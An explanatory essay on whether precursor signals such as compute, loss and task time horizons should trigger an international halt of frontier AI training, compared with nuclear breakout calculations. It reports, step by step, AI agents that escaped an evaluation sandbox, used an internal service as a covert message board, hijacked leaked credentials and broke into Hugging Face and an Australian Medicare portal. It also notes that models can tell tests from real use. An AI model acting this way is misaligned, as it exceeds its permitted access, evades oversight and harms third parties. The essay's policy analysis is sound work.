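# Whether precursor signals should be enough to halt frontier AI training internationally

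## What a training halt is and what could trigger one

In an international training halt, every country that had joined an agreement would be bound to stop some or all frontier AI training, which is the training of models at least as capable as the strongest that already exist. Any such agreement needs a trigger, a condition that starts the halt once the responsible body finds that it has been met. Drafters could tie the trigger to proof that a model has done something dangerous, or to earlier and less direct signs, such as the amount of computation used to train a model or the length of the tasks it can finish. Early signs leave governments more time but are easier to misread, and a mistaken halt would stop costly and useful work in many countries at once.

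### How a frontier model is made

A halt would apply to the training of general-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which write text and code, answer questions and increasingly operate computers. Each model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. A training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the strengths of these connections, called weights, to reduce the model's errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from over 30 countries, divides the development of such models into stages. Two of these stages matter most for a halt.

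Pretraining is the largest stage of training. Developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and a language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has a broad store of information but is not yet much use as an assistant.

Post-training is the further training that turns the base model into something people can use. Developers may train it on chosen examples from one field. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good outputs and penalized for bad ones. The reward sometimes reflects human preferences, and for mathematics and code it can come from an automatic check of the answer.

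Capability can keep rising during a training halt, because developers can improve what a trained model does without a new training run. They can add software that gives the model memory, a browser and other tools, so that it can work as an agent, pursuing a goal with little human oversight. They can also let it use more computation on each problem, writing out intermediate steps before it answers.

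The balance between the stages has shifted over the years, which makes the drafting harder. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi reads OpenAI's own figures as showing that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to models that reason step by step, and that pretraining has only recently begun to improve quickly again.

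### What a halt would stop

A treaty that banned only new pretraining runs would still let developers do reinforcement learning on their existing base models. If thezvi is right, OpenAI relied on that kind of work for more than two years. Banning all training would be too broad, because it would also cover uses such as a hospital adapting an existing model to read its X-rays. This is why the halt is restricted to frontier training, although someone still has to decide whether a long post-training run on an old base model counts.

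Two pauses by companies in 2026 show how much the scope of a halt can vary. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that no security incident had prompted the delay, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that smaller-scale research continued inside the company, and that Amodei acknowledged this research would make up for part of the lost time. OpenAI's pause in September was broader, covering both training and evaluation of most of the company's capable models, according to Business Standard. OpenAI paused because an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and gained internet access without permission.

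Neither pause was a halt in the sense used here, because each company bound only itself and could resume when it chose. No international halt, or international trigger for one, is in force in December 2026. Donald Trump and six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September. Trump called it "morally binding", which Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* contrasts with legally enforceable. Diplomacy between the United States and China has so far produced a channel for reporting AI incidents, a dialogue, and an understanding about military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this understanding appears in no written statement.

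### Direct demonstrations and precursor signals

Company policy contains an earlier version of the trigger idea. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) describes "if-then commitments", under which a developer must have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and must delay deployment or development if necessary. He calls the capability a tripwire. An international trigger would have the same structure, but states would make the commitment and the consequence would be a halt to training.

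The strongest evidence that a model has a dangerous capability is a direct demonstration, in which the model carries out the dangerous activity from start to finish, in a test or in the real world. A precursor signal is a measurable sign, short of such a demonstration, that the model may be close to having the capability.

If the danger named in a treaty were a model that can break into a company's systems without human guidance, an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 would be a direct demonstration. Its agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to an investigation by METR, an independent evaluation group, cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). An earlier result that Bengio and colleagues report would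 be a precursor signal. An AI agent in a competition identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, but finding a flaw is only one step in a break-in. An attacker still has to write code that exploits the flaw, get inside, avoid notice and reach something valuable. The result was a reason to think that autonomous break-ins were coming closer, but it didn't prove that any model could carry one out.

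Whether evidence counts as direct depends on how the treaty words the danger. Karnofsky suggests two cyber tripwires. One is the ability to dramatically strengthen the cyber operations of a moderately resourced state, and the Hugging Face break-in is only indirect evidence of that. The other is the ability to dramatically speed up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new vulnerabilities, and a test of finding vulnerabilities comes close to measuring that danger itself. If the drafters leave the danger vague, the parties will argue about which evidence is direct after the evidence has arrived, when each of them already knows what it would lose from a halt.

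Some tests can come close to demonstrating a dangerous capability without fully doing so. Karnofsky proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests of a capability that anyone could in principle run. One example tests whether a model can guide an amateur all the way through a harmless task as difficult as producing a chemical or biological weapon. A model might pass without raising real-world risk, but he argues that no practical way to check further would remain, so people should assume the capability may well be there and act accordingly.

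Most existing tests are far easier. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites the researcher Luca Righetti's observation that a model that fails a test of a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For instance, a model that answers biology questions well may still be far from able to help a non-expert make a weapon. Easy tests are therefore more useful for reassurance than for justifying a halt. They have also become less reassuring. Bengio and colleagues find that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a poor score may hide a real capability.

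Drafters have five kinds of precursor signal to choose from:

- Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, which developers count in FLOP (floating-point operations).
- Pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity, is a model's average error in predicting the next piece of held-out text (lower is better), and scaling-law forecasts estimate from earlier runs how performance will change as developers add compute and data.
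- Benchmark trends show how quickly scores on fixed, standardised tests rise from one model to the next.
- A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.
- Component-task tests show whether a model can do one step of a dangerous activity, taken by itself.

All five are proxies, which people measure because they cannot measure the thing of interest directly. They become available at different times. A developer can calculate the compute for a training run before it begins. Loss can be measured during pretraining and forecast earlier. Benchmarks, time horizons and component tasks require a model to test, although the trend across past models allows a guess about the next one. The earliest signals tend to be the least specific. A vulnerability-finding test provides information specific to cyber attack, which a compute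 figure does not, but nobody can run the test until the model exists.

### Three meanings of "suffice"

People who ask whether a precursor signal is enough for a halt can mean three quite different things by it.

A signal is enough on its own if crossing its threshold starts the halt regardless of other evidence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research nonprofit, has proposed a flat cap on training compute that works this way.

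A signal is jointly sufficient if it triggers a halt only in combination with other signals. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed loss-based limits that come close to this, since he would base them on "perplexity and other measurements". He addressed companies rather than states and did not set a first limit or a date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

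Crossing a threshold can trigger only an investigation, whose findings then determine whether a halt follows. Scholefield and colleagues recommend such a treaty. Developers above a compute threshold would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. Scholefield and colleagues describe compute as an "initial filter", a phrase they take from earlier work on compute thresholds.

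Much of the disagreement about precursor signals comes from confusing these meanings. One person may say that compute is too crude a measure to stop an industry, and another that no agreement can work without it. Both may be right if the first is talking about compute alone and the second about compute as a reason to investigate. A single treaty can also use compute in several ways. A draft by Tolga Bilge, reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues, would allow training above one compute level only in a joint international laboratory and ban it entirely above a higher level.

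Investigation is a compromise that still carries risk, because an inquiry takes time. Unless the agreement freezes the training run in the meantime, the developer may finish the model before the inspectors report.

### The evidence dilemma

AI capabilities can advance quickly and unexpectedly, so governments will often have to weigh risks before a large body of scientific evidence exists. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Measures taken early on limited evidence may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, and a sudden leap in capabilities could make it impossible to reduce the risk.

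The International AI Safety Report was finished on 5 December 2024 and published in January 2025. In between, OpenAI released early results for a new model, o3, and Bengio had to add a note. He wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning, one that many experts, including him, had until recently thought out of reach. He also pointed out that nobody had evidence of o3's effects in the world. The results were a strong precursor signal with no demonstration behind it, and rules for triggering a halt have to specify what happens in such cases.

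In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues restate the dilemma but put more weight on the fact that capabilities evolve quickly while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. They also warn more strongly about the risks of acting too early, since early measures may be harmful as well as ineffective, and governments may entrench them. Entrenchment should worry anyone drafting a treaty, because a treaty is much harder for states to amend than a company's own policy is for the company to revise. Neither edition recommends a particular policy.

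A trigger can produce a false alarm, by firing when the danger is not near, or a miss, by failing to fire before the danger arrives. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose work Scholefield and colleagues also review, propose reversing the burden of proof, so that developers must supply "affirmative evidence of safety" and nobody has to prove danger first. This helps with misses, but a signal is still needed to determine which training runs the rule covers, and most proposals use compute for that. The required evidence also may not exist yet. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, so a strict version of the rule would halt training by default.

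Another answer is to require less evidence when the potential harm is severe. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, accepts that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire. It still holds that waiting for conclusive evidence is not viable where the harm would be severe, and it defers other risks until more is known about them. Several developers took a similar approach in 2025, Bengio and colleagues report, when they added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, although nobody had shown that they could. But adding safeguards to a product is much less burdensome than an international halt, so this precedent offers only limited support for one.

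The Hugging Face case can support either side. The proof that agents could break into a real company came from a break-in that harmed one. But the damage was limited, and the break-in gave governments direct evidence that no benchmark could have provided. Waiting for a demonstration may sometimes work out this way in cyber security. With biological weapons, the first demonstration outside a laboratory could be an epidemic, which is a reason to accept weaker evidence for them than for cyber attacks.

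## How much warning a halt needs

How early a trigger has to fire depends on how long the response takes. Someone has to measure what a model can do, or notice what it has done, then report it to the responsible body and confirm the report. The parties have to decide on a halt, and developers have to stop their runs. Finally, someone has to secure the weights, because a model remains dangerous if anyone can copy it and switch it back on. States have never gone through these steps together for an AI model, but two incidents in 2026 give a rough idea of how long most of them take.

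### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack grew out of ExploitGym, an evaluation OpenAI was running in July to measure how well models find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned some safeguards off to see the models' full ability. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the internet, but they could fetch software through an internal service called Artifactory. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how the agents exploited flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet and also used the service as a message board.

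The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. The next day an agent uploaded a dataset file designed to make Hugging Face's servers disclose confidential information when they opened it. Agents soon ran their own commands on those servers. In under 13 hours they went from having access to one part of the system to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. OpenAI dates the compromise of these systems to 11–13 July, although Fortune (2026) dates the start of the attack to 9 July.

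Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system, but the company did not yet know whose. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity in its research systems, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face recognised two of them as ones it had already replaced after the attack.

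OpenAI blocked the evaluation that day. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload on that family of models was shut down, and had locked away the weights. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible and models derived from it. It had still missed a saved version of a model from the same family, which it found and shut down on 29 July.

OpenAI could have started much earlier. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through Artifactory, and around that time an internal team saw some of the unauthorised access and the message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A week later the agents' activity crashed Artifactory, and engineers discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service, and cyber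 evaluations resumed on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some of these early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A treaty body could make the same mistake if its inspectors saw a signal, roughly understood its cause, and still decided that it did not justify stopping anything.

### The Medicare portal

The other incident was less damaging but took far longer to come to light. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an experimental OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said that the agent had run into blocks and found a way around them (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). The portal held aggregate data, and OpenAI found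 no evidence that the model had reached patient records.

Neither OpenAI nor the government noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI found it only because it went back through old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, shows that the company's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. The company told the government on 10 September, in an email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, saw the email the following afternoon, began checking it after the weekend and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email arrived.

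Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation before sending a detailed account, and that it now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The account was unreliable despite the wait. The email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but the company's later statement, reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. A treaty could set a short deadline for a first report, with corrections expected afterwards.

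The dates give these times for each step:

| Step | Hugging Face attack | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Measure or notice | 8 days from the first compromise to the alert | Up to 55 days |
| Report | 1 day | About 29 days |
| Confirm | Same day | 5 days |
| Decide | Same day, by one company | 4 more days to reach the prime minister's office |
| Stop the runs | 5 days from the decision | No equivalent |
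| Secure the weights | 9 days from the decision, including the missed version | No equivalent |

### How long states would take

Confirmation was quick in the Hugging Face case because the victim had matching evidence and the two companies were willing to compare what they had. Independent confirmation took much longer. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, published their review on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI had made the connection. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7–13 July. This excluded the warnings in May and June, which would matter most to someone deciding whether a trigger should have fired.

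Both companies were also American. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security writer Bruce Schneier asked readers to imagine that the model had belonged to a Chinese company, and thought the result would have been an international crisis. Under a treaty, a government might well deny such a report, or refuse to hand over logs that would reveal its methods.

The Hugging Face response took 18 days from the first compromise to the shutdown of the last known version, and that was one company acting on its own computers. A slower response might take 98 days, combining the 89 days between the Medicare breach and its confirmation with the nine days OpenAI needed in July to stop and secure its models. That total excludes the time states would need to decide, which neither incident shows. If they took 30 days, which is a guess, the whole response would take 128 days, or a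 little over four months.

States could reduce the warning they need by agreeing on the response in advance. In *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, Truby calls for a UN-backed framework with warning signs, crisis triggers, shutdown measures and a single authorised communication channel. OpenAI has adopted a much faster rule for its own experiments. It expects staff to pause the activity if they receive a severe alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false.

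OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This is the company's judgement in hindsight, and staff who received the 27 June alert let the run continue. The 30-minute rule deals with that problem by making a pause the default. But pausing one experiment for an afternoon causes little disruption, and states would find it much harder to accept the same default for all frontier training.

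### From response time to a threshold

Some precursor signals grow by doubling, and for these drafters can calculate how much warning a threshold gives. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous when its time horizon reaches some level. If the treaty sets its threshold at a fraction f of that level, the horizon still has to double log2(1/f) times before the danger arrives. Multiplying by the doubling time turns this into a period of warning:

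warning time = doubling time × log2(1/f)

With a threshold of 16 hours and a danger level of 160 hours, f is 0.1, so reaching the danger level takes log2(10), or about 3.3, doublings. Recent estimates of the doubling time range from 89 days to about four months, which would give about 10 to 13 months of warning. That would be enough for the 128-day response.

The danger level of 160 hours, or four 40-hour weeks of skilled work, is an assumption. Nobody has shown that catastrophe becomes possible at that point. If the real level were 32 hours, a 16-hour threshold would give only one doubling of warning, or three to four months, and the slow response would finish too late. If the real level were 1,600 hours and the doubling time were four months, the same threshold would trigger a halt about two years early, and the parties would have to forgo frontier training for all that time.

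Drafters can also set the threshold based on how much time a response needs. To allow 128 days when capability doubles every four months, the threshold can be no higher than about 48% of the danger level. If capability doubles every 89 days, the threshold can be no higher than about 37%. For a danger level of 160 hours, those limits are roughly 77 and 59 hours.

These are upper limits, because the formula assumes that someone measures the horizon as soon as it crosses the threshold. In practice, testing has to wait until a model is trained, and by then its horizon may already be well past the threshold. Capability could also start to grow faster, particularly if AI systems take over more of the research.

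A direct demonstration is the case where f equals 1. Since log2(1) is zero, it gives no warning. Anyone who wants to wait for a demonstration has to believe the world can tolerate whatever the model does during the response, whether that takes 18 days or 128.

### Whether a demonstration comes too late

The best-known argument against waiting is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. A fire alarm lets everyone in a building know at once that it is time to leave, and that the others know it too. Yudkowsky argued that no event would do this for AI before it was too late, so people waiting for an unmistakable sign would never act. In her reply, *Beyond fire alarms*, Katja Grace questions whether people need an alarm, since groups have other ways to come to take a danger seriously.

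One argument against waiting is that a model can do harm while its developer is still training or testing it. OpenAI had not released the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, or the one that entered the Medicare portal. A rule that required a dangerous-capability test before release would not have stopped either incident, and the Hugging Face attack arose from a capability test. A trigger that relies on demonstrations therefore needs secure testing, or the demonstration may be the harm that the treaty is meant to prevent.

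Both incidents were recoverable, but the argument for acting early is strongest where recovery is impossible. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that AI development probably has a point of no return, after which humans have lost too much power to correct a failure. MIRI says nobody knows where this point is, and that AI systems doing AI research could quickly bring it closer. It therefore proposes halting all work that advances general AI capabilities as soon as an agreement can be made, for decades if necessary.

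If MIRI is right, the formula cannot be used, because nobody knows the danger level needed to calculate f. The argument then counts against precursor triggers as well as direct demonstrations, since any threshold might be too high. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, likewise wants governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot".

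Support for this view often rests on worst cases. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt quotes a warning by the UK's AI Security Institute about "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". The institute was describing what could happen in a worst-case scenario, and the quotation gives no probability or date. That possibility is a good reason to want a wide margin of warning, but it does not show that the margin has run out.

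### The case for waiting

People who would rather wait can point out that evidence improves with time. After July, OpenAI knew which controls had failed and which behaviour its monitors should detect. A halt in 2025 would have prevented the attack, but it would also have delayed those lessons.

Danger may also grow gradually, as it did at OpenAI. An agent tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory on 8 May, others succeeded on 26 May, agents took administrator control of the service a month later, and Hugging Face's systems were breached on 11 July. Staff therefore had about two months of increasingly serious warnings, but OpenAI let the evaluations continue after each one. This weakens the case for waiting, because gradual danger gives people time to respond only if someone has a duty to act on the early stages.

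A third argument is that societies are better off preparing for harm than trying to prevent the technology. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend this preference for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology*. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to an earlier article by Miotti, applies similar reasoning to biology. It accepts that AI could help design deadly viruses, but points out that the same systems could speed up vaccine development and that a ban might block both. The article proposes that independent experts monitor, test and approve the more powerful systems.

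The two incidents give mixed support to resilience. Hugging Face caught the intruders largely with its own AI tools, and it had replaced at least some of the stolen credentials before OpenAI called. The Australian government did not detect the breach at Services Australia and learned of it 84 days later from the company responsible. Responding in time with vaccines would be harder, because a virus keeps spreading while people develop, manufacture and distribute them. Resilience can justify a later trigger where defenders have shown, as Hugging Face did, that they can detect an attack and recover from it.

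## How nuclear agreements act on signs short of a weapon

Nuclear agreements routinely restrict countries that have no bomb. Inspectors weigh uranium, measure its purity and count the machines that process it, and governments respond to those figures. The most useful example for an AI treaty is the 2015 Iran deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. American negotiators first decided how much warning they wanted, then worked out limits that would provide it and that inspectors could check.

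### Enrichment and separative work

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, with less than 1% uranium-235, the isotope that fuels a nuclear explosion. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, usually in gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the slightly lighter uranium-235 partly separates from the uranium-238. Power plants mostly use uranium enriched to 3–5%, and weapons-grade normally means at least 90%. The same centrifuges can produce both, as Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) explains.

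The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, calls its standard measure of a dangerous amount of material a "significant quantity". For highly enriched uranium (20% or more), it is 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 28 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, describes that amount as roughly the minimum needed to make one explosive device.

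Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). They start from a value function, where x is the fraction of uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture gets closer to either pure isotope. The work is the value of everything that leaves the plant minus the value of what went in:

work = P × V(product) + W × V(waste) − F × V(feed)

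P, W and F are the masses of product, waste and feed in kilograms. Suppose a plant starts with natural uranium at 0.711% and leaves waste at 0.3%. One significant quantity at 90% then takes about 5,360 SWU, divided as follows:

| Enrichment level | Uranium needed for one significant quantity | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 6,060 kg | 0% |
| 3.67% | 740 kg | 64% |
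| 20% | 126 kg | 90% |
| 60% | 42 kg | 98% |
| 90% | 28 kg | 100% |

Most of the enrichment work comes early because that is when the plant removes most of the unwanted uranium-238. It removes more than five tonnes of material between natural uranium and 3.67% enrichment, compared with 14 kg between 60% and 90%.

The enrichment level is therefore a misleading measure of progress unless it is converted into work. Enriching uranium to 3.67% takes nearly two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90%. A country that stops at 3.67% still has 36% of the work left, about 15 times as much as a country that has reached 60%. A limit that allows most of the work can therefore still add a lot of time, provided that the country can't build up a large stockpile enriched to just below the limit.

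### Turning a year of warning into limits

Breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough nuclear material for its first weapon, not including the time needed to build the weapon itself. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, a guide to breakout calculations from an American nonprofit, estimates that building the weapon would take several months or longer. But Iran could hide that work more easily than large-scale enrichment, so governments concentrate on the material.

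Before the negotiations, Iran's breakout time was two to three months, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021). The American negotiators had instructions to extend it to one year and keep it there for at least a decade. Breakout time depends on the size and enrichment level of the uranium stockpile and the number and efficiency of the centrifuges, according to JINSA (2022), an American advocacy institute. The deal restricted all four. Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium, and use only 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, for enrichment.

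The estimate that Iran would have needed a year to enrich enough uranium for one bomb follows from these limits and the value function, which is used to calculate enrichment work. The 300 kg limit applied to uranium in the form of gas, which contains about 203 kg of uranium. That is just over a quarter of the 740 kg needed for one bomb, so Iran would have had to enrich natural uranium to make up the difference. The remaining enrichment would have taken about 4,400 separative work units (SWU), which 5,060 centrifuges could complete in a year if each did about 0.87 SWU.

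At the same output per machine, neither the stockpile limit nor the centrifuge limit alone would have achieved this. Breakout would have taken about five months with 5,060 machines and plenty of 3.67% uranium, and about three months with the 300 kg limit but the 19,000 centrifuges Iran had before the deal. These simplified figures assume that every centrifuge is an IR-1 and leave out the time needed to rearrange the machines for higher enrichment.

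Defense One compares the limits to sliders, because negotiators could relax one and tighten another without changing the breakout time. That flexibility is attractive in a treaty between countries that want to protect different parts of their programmes.

Outside experts disagreed about the one-year figure, mostly because they made different assumptions about how much each centrifuge could produce. The Washington Institute cited a rule of thumb, drawn from unclassified American information, that 5,000 P-1 centrifuges (the Pakistani design behind the IR-1) could make enough material for a bomb in about six months. That implies more than twice the output per machine in the calculation above. The official estimate relied on the actual performance of Iran's machines, which was well below the design's theoretical output.

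The deal also allowed Iran to introduce better centrifuges over time. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016), an American research group, examined Iran's unpublished enrichment plan and estimated that breakout time would fall to four months by year 13. Iran could have reached this without breaking any rule. Four months is slightly less than the 128 days that a slow response to a dangerous AI model might take. JINSA argues that a breakout time under two months could be too short for the United States and its partners to detect a breakout and respond effectively.

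### What happened to the Iran deal

In 2018 Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal. Iran responded by running more centrifuges and enriching uranium beyond the deal's 3.67% limit. In September 2019 it stopped observing the limits on research into advanced centrifuges, and by December 2020 its breakout time had fallen to about three to four months. In April 2021 it began enriching to 60%.

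Returning to the old limits would no longer have fully restored the old warning time, because Iran could dismantle its advanced centrifuges but not unlearn what it had discovered by running them (Arms Control Association, 2022). The association expected this to shorten the 12-month figure only slightly. *Coming Up Short*, a post on a personal blog, estimates that the deal's stockpile limits would now give only four to five months of warning.

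Just before Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, or about ten significant quantities at 42 kg each. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, also estimated that Iran could build up to ten bombs if it chose to, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Even the 5,060 old centrifuges allowed under the deal could have enriched 42 kg of this uranium to weapons grade in about ten days, and by then Iran had more and better centrifuges.

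European governments restored UN sanctions that September through the deal's "snapback" mechanism. Its drafters had designed the mechanism so that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. The governments acted after Iran failed to enter direct talks with the United States, cooperate fully with inspectors and explain what had happened to its stockpile. In October Iran declared the deal over, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026).

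A second war began in February 2026. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that by November the IAEA still could not locate the 440.9 kg, or another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. Its inspectors had made near-daily visits before June 2025. In 2026 they could visit only the Bushehr power plant, and the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Grossi has seen no sign that Iran is rebuilding the damaged sites. But without knowing where the uranium is or how many centrifuges still work, nobody outside Iran can calculate its breakout time with any confidence.

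Military action followed IAEA findings in 2025 and 2026, and Iran has accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' authority as cover for their attacks. Whether or not that accusation is fair, a government that expects a bad inspection report to lead to bombing has a strong reason to keep inspectors out. An AI agreement would face the same problem if countries came to see its triggers as a pretext for attacks on their data centres.

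### Capability and intent

Breakout time measures what a country could do if it tried. US intelligence agencies have judged since 2007 that Iran has the technical and industrial capacity to make nuclear weapons if it decides to. In March 2025 Iran was very close to having the material for a weapon, but Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that the agencies still believed it was not building one.

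One argument for acting on capability is that evidence of a decision to build a weapon might come too late. A breakout time of days would leave almost no time to respond, and the Arms Control Association notes that American intelligence expected Iran to use secret sites if it ever tried to build a bomb. However, Iran had been close for years without building one, and the IAEA lost most of its ability to monitor the programme because of the strikes. The strikes also changed what Iran could do next, so later events can't show whether it would have built a bomb if left alone.

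Intent matters less for AI than for nuclear weapons. Enriched uranium stays where it is until someone decides to use it, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone at OpenAI deciding that they should. AI developers are also already trying to make their models more capable, so a company could reach a dangerous capability just by continuing its current work, whereas Iran would have had to change course to build a bomb. Both differences support acting on signs of capability in AI, as long as those signs are reliable.

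### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, and officials intercepted a shipment in Jordan. CIA analysts believed that Iraq wanted the tubes for rotors, the cylinders that spin inside centrifuges. Centrifuge experts at the US Department of Energy thought the tubes were more likely for artillery rockets, because Iraq had used tubes of the same size in rockets before and the walls were thicker than a good rotor needs.

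Most of the agencies sided with the CIA and saw the tubes as evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Their joint assessment, the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, recorded both this view and the dissent. The Energy Department agreed that Iraq was reviving the programme, but for other reasons. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented the tubes to the UN Security Council in February 2003.

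IAEA inspectors had returned to Iraq by then and were investigating the question. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's head, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything except rockets. The United States and its allies invaded about two weeks later. The Iraq Survey Group, which they sent to search for banned weapons, found no revived nuclear programme.

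The tubes were one of several arguments for the war, so a correct reading might not have prevented it. But the case shows that governments can misread an ambiguous precursor even when the right explanation is available. A tube can be part of a centrifuge or a rocket, and counting them more carefully would not have settled which. A model's skill at finding software flaws is similarly ambiguous, because defenders need that skill as much as attackers.

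The inspectors' work supports using ambiguous signals to start an investigation. They reached the right answer before the war began, less than four months after returning to the country. An agreement that relied on such an investigation would have to require its members to wait for the result.

### Proposals for an AI breakout time

Several writers have applied breakout time to AI, but they don't all measure the same thing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, defines it as the time an actor would need to carry out particular prohibited AI activities. Its examples are open questions, mostly about hardware, such as how long China or North Korea would take to make an advanced AI chip, or how long a state would need to build a secret data centre.

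*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the fastest build of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and that the fastest planned build at gigawatt scale, roughly the output of a large power station, is expected to take 12 months. The paper uses these times to consider how much notice a country should have to give before leaving an agreement, so that the remaining members could stay ahead of it.

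*AI breakout time*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2026, is much closer to the Iran deal. It defines breakout time as how long a skilled and well-resourced team would need to get from the most capable permitted AI to a gravely dangerous one. The essay is concerned with AI that can improve itself without human help and AI that can carry out biological attacks. It recommends a target of two to three years, so that the real figure would still be at least one year if the estimate were badly wrong. Negotiators could reach the target through different combinations of limits, for example by permitting a stronger model but fewer chips.

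According to the essay, fully self-improving AI is only one to two years away, which means the world has already missed the target. The essay therefore suggests going beyond a halt and destroying the weights of the strongest existing models, including GPT-6. Anyone who thinks the danger is further off could accept the same method and see no need to destroy existing models.

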